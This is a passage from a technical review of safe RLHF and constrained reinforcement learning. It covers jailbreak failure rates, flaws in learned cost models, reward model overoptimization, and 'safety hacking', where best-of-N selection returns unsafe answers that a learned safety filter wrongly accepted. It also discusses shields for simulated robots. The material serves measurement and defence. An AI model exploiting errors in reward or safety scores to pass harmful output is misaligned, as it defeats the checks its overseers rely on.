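In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) used JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts, to test a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF. They gave it 20 prompts in each of ten categories, and human evaluators judged 86 of the 200 answers (43%) unsafe. The rate ranged from 10% for economic harm to 60% for malware and hacking. If a chatbot failed on 43% of jailbreaks and 2.45% of other prompts, and jailbreaks made up a tenth of its prompts, its overall failure rate would be 6.5%.

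One alternative is to compare whole distributions of cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, order the scores of the new chatbot and of a reference chatbot from lowest to highest and compare them at each quantile *q*. They require

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa ,$$

where *Q* is the score at that quantile and κ is the required improvement. They report less harmful answers than Safe RLHF gives, including on HarmBench, a set of prompts unlike the training data. However, the formula ignores any quantile at which the new chatbot is worse. If scores fell by 2 in the lowest 95% of answers and rose by 2 in the worst 5%, the integral would be 1.9, with nothing subtracted for the worse tail. The paper also proposes weighting the quantiles. With all the weight on the worst 5%, the integral would be zero and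 the chatbot would fail.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe only if its own score is zero or less. A simpler option is to use this definition in a chance constraint, which can limit the share of answers that score above zero.

### What high-confidence RLHF certifies

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. The test uses held-out prompts and a t-test to bound the average score that the trained cost model gives the chatbot's answers. During training, the algorithm tightens the limit by a multiple of the scores' standard deviation so that the chatbot is more likely to pass the test.

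The test was tried 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with a permitted error probability of 10%. Every candidate passed, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, but these trials weren't independent, because each used 1,000 cases resampled from the same data. The trials also don't show how often the test rejects an unsafe model, because no candidate was over the limit.

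A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and five limits between 0 and −12, with one run for each. Ordinary Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, −9 and −12, while the high-confidence version met all five. GPT-4 also compared the two chatbots on 100 new prompts and judged the high-confidence version's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. If the chatbots were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

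Chittepu and colleagues used a single cost model to guide the training, score the test answers and judge whether a trial had failed, so an answer it wrongly scored as harmless counted as harmless at every stage. They also state that the guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They warn that harmful prompts could become more common and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

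Their cost model has a further weakness. They left out the label terms and trained it on comparisons alone. Each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt *x*, so the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. For any function *b* of the prompt, the scores

$$C'(x,y)=C(x,y)+b(x)$$

fit the comparisons exactly as well, yet the average cost changes by the average of *b*(*x*). Comparisons therefore can't show whether an average is above or below zero. A limit of −12 is stricter than one of −9 for a given cost model, but neither corresponds to a known amount of harm. The average can also move when the mix of prompts changes, even if the answers are equally harmful. Restoring the label terms, or setting the limit with human labels, would give the number a meaning.

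### Whether cost models penalize harmless answers

Pandit and colleagues argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words rather than meaning. In one example, a user writing a book asked how a character could pick a basic lock, and the chatbot replied that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. The cost model classed this answer as unsafe, with a score of 0.80. It also classed as unsafe a reply that refused to explain how to trick people into giving access to government databases and called the practice dangerous and unethical. A developer could test whether particular words cause the high scores by replacing them with neutral ones and checking whether the score falls.

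The replacement is a classifier built on Llama-2-7B-chat that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Pandit and colleagues trained it on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons. They also trained a version on Safe RLHF's own data and tested it on 1,000 labelled answers from the same source. In a separate experiment, people checked how a Safe RLHF chatbot and a chatbot trained with the new method answered 1,000 prompts.

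The next table gives each cost model's error rates. In the second experiment, the reported human verdicts cover only the answers each cost model passed, so the last four rows are bounds calculated from the counts.

| Answers scored | Cost model | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF test data | Safe RLHF | 0% | 91% |
| Safe RLHF test data | Replacement | 1.5% | 5% |
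| Safe RLHF chatbot | Safe RLHF | At most 11% | At least 88% |
| Safe RLHF chatbot | Replacement | At least 25% | At most 23% |
| New method's chatbot | Safe RLHF | At most 23% | At least 74% |
| New method's chatbot | Replacement | At least 35% | At most 11% |

The replacement raised far fewer false alarms, which make a chatbot less useful, but it missed at least a quarter of the harmful answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot and at least a third of those from the chatbot trained with it. Missed harms let a chatbot exceed its true limit without the score showing it. Pandit and colleagues emphasize that about 91% of the answers each cost model passed from the Safe RLHF chatbot were safe. That figure hides how many more harmful answers the replacement missed, because it passed 786 answers and the original only 94.

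The first row is also hard to reconcile with the original results. Flagging 422 of 466 safe answers gives an accuracy of 58%, but Dai and colleagues reported about 86% for their final cost models. On this test set, a model with 86% accuracy could flag at most 30% of the safe answers. An error in the zero point could explain the difference. If every score were too high by a similar amount, the cost model would miss no harmful answers and flag most safe ones, as it did here. A developer can check this by trying higher thresholds. If one separates safe answers from harmful ones, the cost model ranks answers well and only its zero point is wrong.

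Pandit and colleagues instead blame comparisons in general. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels and push a safe answer above zero. This would be a real problem if each label entered the loss once, but in the loss that Dai and colleagues give, both labels enter with every comparison. Suppose one safe answer has a score of −0.9, and annotators rate a second safe answer as more harmful. The terms that involve the second answer's score, *C*₂, are

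$$-\log\sigma(C_2+0.9)-\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

However often the comparison is repeated, their sum is smallest at *C*₂ = −0.45, which is still on the safe side. The evidence against the original cost model therefore comes from the experiments rather than from this argument.

Results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts, are weaker evidence for the replacement than they seem. The replacement scored 0.91 to 0.96 and the original 0.07 to 0.32, but human judges scored only 0.89 to 0.92. The score seems to rise as a cost model passes more answers, so a model that passed everything would get a perfect score. Agreement with people on each answer would be a better test.

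### Does the new certificate avoid the problem?

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty λ on any excess of the average score over the limit. Their theorem, the source of the word "certifiable", bounds the excess *v* if training finds the exact optimum. Suppose every reward lies between −*R* and *R*. A chatbot within the limit has a penalized reward of at least −*R*, while the optimum has at most *R* − λ*v*. The optimum can't be the worse of the two, so

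$$v \le \frac{2R}{\lambda}.$$

The paper gives the bound as *R*/λ, which requires rewards that are never negative. The experiments used a penalty of 20. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, the bound would be 1, the whole range of the score, so it would rule nothing out. The theorem also doesn't cover prompts other than those used in training, or establish that scores are correct, so a chatbot could satisfy it exactly while the cost model missed a third of the harm.

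The method still improved safety in tests that didn't depend on its cost model. The table gives results on the 200 JailbreakBench prompts, judged by people and by WildGuard, a separate safety classifier.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
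| Replacement | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Replacement | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing the cost model alone raised the share of answers that people judged safe by 14 points. Some of the gain may come from the data, because the replacement's training set contained many jailbreaks and included prompts written in the style of JailbreakBench. Dai and colleagues had found the opposite, that a plain safety classifier reduced harm much less than a cost model trained on both comparisons and labels. Settling the question would require training both kinds of cost model from the same base model and on the same answers.

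### Applying the limit when the chatbot answers

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. In its simplest form, the system generates several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest value of *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is the reward score and *c* is the cost score. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and another has a reward of 4 and a cost of −1. The system returns the first when λ = 0, but the second when λ = 0.6, because the values are then 3.2 and 4.6.

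To set λ, the developer samples several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts, then weights each answer in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right),$$

where β controls how far the weights may move from the original chatbot's distribution. The weighted average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the value that brings it to the limit. The paper proves that the error in λ shrinks with more prompts and more answers per prompt. Choosing the best of a few answers only approximates the weighted distribution, so the developer should also measure the average cost of the answers the system actually returns.

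The developer can recalibrate λ within hours when the mix of prompts changes, without retraining the chatbot. Chittepu and colleagues warn that calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between the calibration prompts and those in deployment. They suggest resampling the calibration set many times and using one of the higher values of λ that result. This allows for chance variation among the calibration prompts, but resampling can't add kinds of prompts missing from the set.

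Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on 1,024 prompts from *BeaverTails* (2023), a human-labelled data set they also used to train their cost model. The cost model from the Safe RLHF project scored answers chosen with λ = 0 as highly harmful and those chosen with the calibrated λ of 0.6 as much less so. GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10 and gave the two sets similar scores. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, and they conclude that GPT merges the two qualities into one.

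This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the cost model was right. The method may have chosen answers with lower scores that were no less harmful, and two cost models trained on similar data could share the error. Human labels for a few hundred pairs of answers, one chosen with λ = 0 and one with λ = 0.6, would distinguish the two explanations.

### Scores on unfamiliar prompts

Direct evidence on how cost models score unfamiliar prompts is limited. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly. In the second, after the researchers had added prompts from their attacks, a newly trained cost model classified 84.5% correctly. Accuracy at ranking pairs hardly changed, from 74.5% to 76.1%, so the harder data mainly affected the boundary between safe and harmful. Each cost model was trained on data from its own round, so the first would probably have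 done worse on the new prompts, which were unlike any in its training data.

Researchers also use these cost models outside their original setting. *SEDATE* (2026), a study of aggression in language models across languages, scores answers with the Safe RLHF cost model and divides each score by the answer's length. Dividing by length doesn't change which answers score above zero, but it gives long harmful answers less weight in the average. The study also uses a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, to measure the share of unsafe answers. Comparing the two can reveal disagreements, but only speakers of each language can tell which is right.

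### Checks to make before relying on the limit

The developer should collect fresh human labels on answers from the finished chatbot, because training toward low scores can favour answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. The prompts should be a random sample from current use, or from a pilot if the chatbot isn't yet in use. At least two people should label each answer without seeing its score. Safe RLHF's annotators agreed on harm only two-thirds of the time, so the developer should report disagreements rather than only the majority vote.

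These labels can also give an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers without using the cost model. If people judge 20 of 500 randomly chosen answers harmful, then with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 5.8% for that mix of prompts and those labelling rules.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the cost model when harm is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the cost model misses 20% of the harmful answers and flags 2% of the safe ones. It makes 40 + 196 = 236 errors, an accuracy of 97.6%. A model that passed every answer would have an accuracy of 98%. The developer should therefore report the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f* separately. If *h* is the true share of harmful answers,

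$$\text{flagged share} = (1-m)\,h + f\,(1-h).$$

In the example, the cost model flags 3.6% of answers when 2% are harmful. If a wave of jailbreaks raised the harmful share to 20%, the model would flag 17.6%. With the same error rates, the flagged share is too high in the first case and too low in the second, so a correction that works for one mix of prompts can fail for another.

To measure the miss rate, the developer has to label answers that the cost model passed. In the example, 9,644 answers pass and 40 of them are harmful, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two harmful answers. If people found none in the sample, as many as 58 of the answers that passed could still be harmful. Testing the cost model on known harmful answers is more efficient. If it catches all 59 in a set of 59, its miss rate for answers of that kind is below 5%, with 95% confidence.

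The developer needs such a set for each important type of prompt, including medical questions, fiction, jailbreaks and each language in use. The developer also needs a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, to measure false alarms. Within each type, the developer can group answers by score and compare the share that people call harmful with σ(*C*). If half of the answers scoring near −3 are harmful, the boundary for that type is near −3 rather than zero, and a limit set at zero is too loose.

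## How selecting for high reward exploits errors in a learned safety score

People usually measure a safety model's miss rate by checking its decisions on a random sample of answers. But many systems generate several answers, discard those the safety model rejects, and return the one with the highest reward score. If the harmful answers that the safety model accepts also tend to earn high rewards, they will be more common among the returned answers than in the sample.

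### Overoptimization of learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar effect for reward alone. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of its comparisons. They then generated *n* answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grew, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and then fell. It followed the curve

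$$R = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and has disappeared by *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning against the proxy also made the gold score rise and then fall.

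The true reward can fall as the proxy score rises only if the proxy's errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. Ordinary noise can't cause the fall. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of true reward on average. Selection then raises the true reward by less than it raises the proxy score, but doesn't lower it.

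Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that selecting for high reward can exploit a reward model's errors even when its average error is small. That average covers the answers the original model usually gives, but selecting from many answers favours rare ones that hardly affect the average. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They built a proxy that was correct except in the top 5% of its scores, where it ranked answers in the wrong order. With about 50 or more candidates, a less aggressive selection rule achieved 10% more true reward than picking the top score.

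Training the proxy on more data raises the achievable gold reward slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits the best achievable gain in gold reward with a straight line in √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The experiments increased *M* from 600 to 300,000. If the line continued, *M* would have to reach about 1.2 billion to produce the same improvement again.

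### Contamination and amplification

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied what happens when the safety check is also learned. In their procedure, a chatbot generates *N* independent answers to a prompt, and a safety model accepts those that score above a threshold. The system returns the accepted answer with the highest reward score, or nothing if no answer is accepted. They call it safety hacking when the system returns an answer that passes the safety model but is unsafe.

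They divide the problem into contamination and amplification. Contamination means that some of the answers the safety model accepts are unsafe. Amplification means that the share of unsafe answers grows when the system selects for reward.

In the simulation, 39% of generated answers are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the safety model correctly rejects the other 60%. A system that picked an accepted answer at random would therefore return an unsafe one 2.5% of the time (1 in 40), whatever the value of *N*.

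Selecting for reward can favor unsafe answers. In the simulation, safe accepted answers have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones only 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe answers and 1.0 for the unsafe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

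A rough calculation shows why. About 3,200 of 8,192 candidates are safe accepted answers, and the best of them typically scores about 1.5. Only about 80 are unsafe accepted answers, but nearly a tenth of those score above 1.5, so we should expect about eight to score higher than every safe answer. When Wachi and colleagues used the same error size for safe and unsafe answers, the unsafe share fell to zero by *N* = 32.

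### The theorem on reward tails

For any reward score *t*, let *a* be the probability that a single generated answer is safe, accepted and scores above *t*. Let *b* be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe answer returned}) \;\ge\; (1-a)^N-(1-a-b)^N .$$

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above *t* and no safe accepted answer does. Whenever this happens, the system returns an unsafe answer.

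Now set *t* to the highest score that any safe accepted answer can reach. Then *a* is zero, and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − *b*)ᴺ. With *b* = 0.01, it gives:

| Answers generated | Chance of returning an unsafe one, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

The safety model could be correct on 99% of all generated answers and still allow this. If the developer generates 100 times as many answers, *b* must be about 100 times smaller to keep the same bound.

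The same argument gives an upper bound on the chance of returning an unsafe answer, which is useful when safe answers earn the highest rewards. If a developer expects five safe accepted answers above some reward and only 0.02 unsafe ones, that chance is at most 0.02 + *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.027.

For large *N*, the result depends on whether the safe or unsafe accepted answers have the heavier upper tail, meaning more answers with extremely high scores. Suppose that as *N* grows, the expected number of safe accepted answers above some threshold, which may change with *N*, shrinks to zero, while the expected number of unsafe ones above it grows without limit. The probability of returning an unsafe answer then approaches one.

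Selecting for high reward can exploit errors in the safety score even when both learned scores have a small average error. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible answers, both accepted, in which the unsafe one has a slightly higher reward score. If the unsafe answer appears with probability 0.001, the root-mean-square error of the safety score is at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error of the reward score can be arbitrarily small, because only the order of the two answers matters. With 3,000 candidates, the system still returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

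### The experiment with a language model

Wachi and colleagues tested the procedure on 714 prompts from three public sets of harmful requests and used another 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, generated 256 answers to each prompt. In the main experiments, Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers for safety, and Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, ranked the accepted ones. The researchers repeated the ranking with another reward model, Skywork, and the filtering with another safety model, ShieldGemma. A HarmBench classifier labeled the returned answers as safe or unsafe.

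The table excludes cases in which the system returned nothing. The last two columns split the unsafe share at *N* = 256 by whether the system also had a safe accepted answer to choose from. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Safety model | Reward model | Unsafe share, *N* = 1 | Unsafe share, *N* = 256 | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
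| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

At *N* = 256, the unsafe share in the first two rows was twice as high with Beaver as with Skywork. Only the ranking can explain this difference, because the generated answers, the safety model's decisions and the HarmBench labels were all the same. Among accepted answers with very high scores, unsafe ones were relatively more common under Beaver and safe ones under Skywork. The comparison between these two rows is much stronger evidence than the last column, to which Wachi and colleagues attribute the rise with Beaver. That column must start from zero at *N* = 1 with any reward model, because there is only one answer to choose from. It also rose with Skywork, although the total fell.

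The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is probably not due to chance, since the second figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The evidence from ShieldGemma is weaker, with a rise of 2.7 points and standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. But that rise excludes attempts where the system returned no answer, which made up 14.2% of attempts at *N* = 1 and only 1.3% at *N* = 256. As a share of all attempts, unsafe answers rose more, from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

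The theorem's certainty applies to a single prompt, so an overall rate of 13.4% doesn't contradict it. If unsafe answers have the heavier tail on 20% of prompts, the overall rate must eventually reach at least 20%, but it need not go higher. Skywork's good result at 256 answers doesn't guarantee a good result at 10,000. All the prompts were harmful requests, so these rates don't estimate how often the system would return an unsafe answer in ordinary use.

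### Why another classifier's verdict isn't the truth

The HarmBench classifier is also a learned model, and Wachi and colleagues say that they don't treat its labels as ground truth. Suppose, using invented figures, that it misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. By the earlier formula for the flagged share, the reported rates of 9.1%, 13.4% and 6.8% would then correspond to true rates of 4.8%, 9.9% and 2.1%. The order stays the same, but the true rate with Beaver would have about doubled, while the reported rate rose by about half.

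Even the order depends on the classifier having the same error rates for every set of returned answers, and selection can change those rates. If selecting with Beaver returns more long, detailed answers and the classifier wrongly flags many of them, part of the measured rise is false alarms. If the classifier tends to miss harm in such answers, the true rise is larger than measured. The ShieldGemma test can't show whether either happens because it used the same HarmBench labels.

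A developer could add the HarmBench classifier to the filter, which would bring the measured rate to zero because the same classifier measures it. The answers that both models wrongly accept would remain, and the reward model could still give them high scores. To find out how often the system returns such answers, people need to label its returned answers at the value of *N* that it will use, because labels on randomly chosen accepted answers measure only contamination.

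### What limiting concentration can repair

One way to reduce amplification is to limit how strongly the system favours any accepted answer. Let *w* be the probability that the system returns a given answer, divided by its probability under random selection from accepted answers. The average of *w* under random selection is 1. Let *C* be the average of *w*², which measures concentration, and let κ be the unsafe share of accepted answers. Then

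$$\big|\,\text{unsafe share returned}-\kappa\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)} .$$

The proof uses the same fact about covariances as the earlier bound on covariate shift. The next table gives the largest unsafe share that the bound allows.

| Concentration *C* | If 1% of accepted answers are unsafe | If 9% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | 1% | 9% |
| 1.1 | 4% | 18% |
| 2 | 11% | 38% |
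| 5 | 21% | 66% |
| 128 (best of 256 accepted answers) | No limit | No limit |

For a system that always returns the highest-scoring of *N* accepted answers, *C* is about *N*/2, so the protection disappears as *N* grows. With a fixed limit on *C*, the bound is the same for every *N*.

Wachi and colleagues enforce such a limit with constrained pessimistic sampling, which builds on the work of Huang and colleagues. The method clips extreme reward scores, then chooses at random among the accepted answers. An answer's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and answers below the cutoff are never chosen. A parameter β sets how gradual the increase is, and *C* is at most 1 plus the range of clipped scores divided by β. In the simulation, β = 1 kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every *N*. With β = 0.02, it reached 15% at *N* = 8,192.

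Limiting concentration cannot remove unsafe answers that the safety model has already accepted. Even random selection from the accepted answers returns unsafe ones at the contamination rate κ, and only a better or stricter safety model lowers that rate. A small average error in the safety score does limit κ. If the score has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the threshold is 0.95 and the safety model accepts 83% of answers, κ is at most 1.3%.

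Limiting concentration can also prevent useful selection. With Skywork, choosing the highest reward lowered the share of unsafe answers to 6.8%, compared with 8.7% for constrained pessimistic sampling. A developer should therefore use human labels to compare both methods with random selection before choosing one.

Developers more often limit KL divergence, but this gives weaker protection. Choosing the best of 256 answers gives a KL divergence of only 4.5 nats from the original model, even though *C* is 128. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy under a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high reward score while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, and the penalty works better in that case. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a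 KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early.

A developer can also choose *N* by measurement. Khalaf and colleagues collect true rewards for a sample of answers and calculate where further selection stops helping. If the true reward rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases, its average changes direction at most once as *N* grows. They claim this for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold in general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.63 at *N* = 3, 0.27 at *N* = 30, 0.70 at *N* = 250 and 0.05 at *N* = 3,000. The unsafe share could fluctuate in the same way, so a developer should measure it at the planned *N* instead of extrapolating from smaller values.

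### Training a policy against a learned cost

Selection can also use the safety score directly. In the Lagrangian method of Chittepu and colleagues, for example, an answer ranks higher if the cost model underestimates its harm. Training with a Lagrange multiplier also tends to favor such answers over many updates, but there is little direct evidence of how much harm results.

The best evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained some policies on the simulator's true costs and others on costs learned from comparisons and safety labels, as in Safe RLHF. The table gives the true cost of the final policies, averaged over five runs.

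| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Trained on learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 |

The policies trained on learned costs exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, and by 20–35% on the three navigation tasks (Goal, Push and Button). Li and colleagues explain that one collision often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs. A cost model trained mainly to rank episodes underestimates these extremes, so its average is too low. They don't attribute the excess to selection, and the model's error could be present before any policy trains against it.

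One of their comparisons hints at an effect of training. Their cost model gives unsafe episodes higher scores. When they kept this model fixed while the policy trained, the true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push. When they updated it with labels on the policy's current behaviour, the true costs were 18.5 and 34.9. We would expect this if the policy had moved toward behaviour that the fixed model scored too low. But the updates also recalibrated the model to match the observed rate of unsafe episodes, which could have lowered the true cost by itself.

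The evidence is clearer for a related error in cost critics, which estimate the future total of a known cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost favours estimates that are too low. If four actions each have a true cost of 10 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate averages 7.9. The researchers compared critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation during training with both CPO and a Lagrangian method. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction for a Lagrangian version of SAC, another common algorithm.

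*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm if they don't change how it ranks actions, whereas underestimated costs can make an unsafe policy appear to meet its limit. The paper's method trains several cost critics and estimates cost as their average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Like SPiDR's comparison of simulators, this fails when all the critics share an error. The critics learn to predict costs that the environment reports, so a model of human judgments could be wrong in ways that these experiments don't cover.

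None of these studies isolates the effect of training a language model against a cost model. Human annotators found that harmful answers fell under Safe RLHF, which is some evidence against severe exploitation, but each round used a new cost model. Chittepu and colleagues couldn't detect exploitation in their evaluation of high-confidence RLHF, because they scored the answers with the same cost model they had trained against. A direct test would keep the cost model and the prompts fixed, save the chatbot at intervals during training, and have people label the same number of accepted answers from each version. If the harmful share of accepted answers rose while the average cost score stayed within its limit, training would be the likely cause.

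## Enforcing and monitoring the constraint after deployment

A test before deployment covers one system and one source of cases. Once the system is in use, the developer can also check each action before it takes effect, or keep measuring the constrained quantity and intervene when it exceeds the tolerance. Checking each action suits a robot, because a single action can cause the harm. The bank has to keep measuring, because no single lending decision violates a limit on a gap between rates.

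### A shield that infers hidden changes

The shield for diabetes patients kept a fixed margin for prediction error. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) instead set the margin from the shield's own recent errors. In their simulations, gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping take new values at the start of each episode, and the robots can't observe these values directly.

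The shield infers them from how the robot moves. Before training the policy, the researchers fit a set of neural networks *g*₁ to *g*ₖ to 1,000 recorded episodes, so that each network captures one pattern of movement. The predicted next state is a weighted sum of these patterns:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^k b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

During an episode, only the weights *b* change, and a least-squares fit to recent movements updates them quickly. The weights also describe the current physics, since a slippery floor produces different weights from a rough one. The policy receives them as an extra input.

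At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is so far from every hazard that no single action could reach one, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads.
3. For each action, it takes the predicted distance to the nearest hazard and subtracts the required distance and twice the error margin Γ. The margin counts twice because the prediction can misplace both the robot and the hazard.
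4. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive result. If no action has a positive result, it takes the one with the highest.

The shield sets its margin, Γ, by conformal prediction. It ranks *n* past prediction errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the accepted rate of errors larger than Γ. With δ = 2% and 100 past errors, Γ is the second-largest error. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it exceeds Γ about 2% of the time. A robot's successive errors depend on one another, so the shield uses an adaptive version that adjusts Γ during the episode to keep that rate near 2%. The shield has no calibrated margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects errors.

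### What the margin guarantees

On a step where some action passes the check, a violation requires a prediction error larger than Γ, which has probability at most δ. On a step where no action passes, a violation may be certain. If ε̄ is the long-run share of steps where no action passes, then

$$\text{share of steps with a violation} \;\le\; \delta + \bar\varepsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

With δ = 2%, the bound is 2% if a safe action always exists and 6.9% if none exists on one step in twenty. The theorem doesn't limit ε̄, so the developer has to measure it. The theorem also assumes that the adaptive margin keeps its 2% miss rate. Even if the margin misses only 2% of the time on average, the misses can cluster in the most dangerous moments, such as when the robot first meets an unfamiliar obstacle.

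Kwon and colleagues tested two robots on four tasks each. They extended RCPO, a standard constrained algorithm, with the shield and a training penalty on actions with high expected cost. The table comes from an experiment that varied the number of actions the shield samples. It shows the percentage of steps with a violation, averaged over three training runs.

| Robot and task | RCPO alone | Combined, 5 actions | Combined, 10 actions |
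|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Point, Button | 1.69 | 2.43 | 1.98 |
| Point, Push | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Point, Circle | 2.47 | 1.38 | 2.16 |
| Car, Goal | 2.23 | 2.12 | 1.84 |
| Car, Button | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Car, Push | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Car, Circle | 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.44 |

The combined method had fewer violations than RCPO on six of the eight tasks when it sampled five actions, but on only four tasks when it sampled ten. Many of the differences are smaller than the spread between training runs. Kwon and colleagues suggest that sampling more actions didn't reliably help because large prediction errors can give unsafe actions good scores. They trained every agent to a cost limit of zero, so every figure in the table is a violation.

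The paper reports a clearer advantage for the combined method in tests with more obstacles and with physical properties outside the training range. The method kept a good balance between reward and violations in these tests, while CPO and another cautious method stayed safe by giving up reward. This is encouraging because the competing algorithms received the true physical properties as inputs, while the shield had to infer them. But all the tests were in simulation, and the hidden properties stayed fixed during each episode, so the tests didn't cover sudden changes such as a burst tyre.

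The shield made episodes 5–45% slower to run and checked actions on 7–29% of steps. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting how often it checks actions. A sudden rise in this rate after deployment would be a sign to the developer that the robot is spending more time near hazards, even before any violation.

### Generating scenarios to tighten a safety bound

A shield can block only the dangers it predicts. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) describes a method that searches for situations in which a policy's safety is uncertain and trains the policy further on them. Developers can use it before release or when updating a deployed policy.

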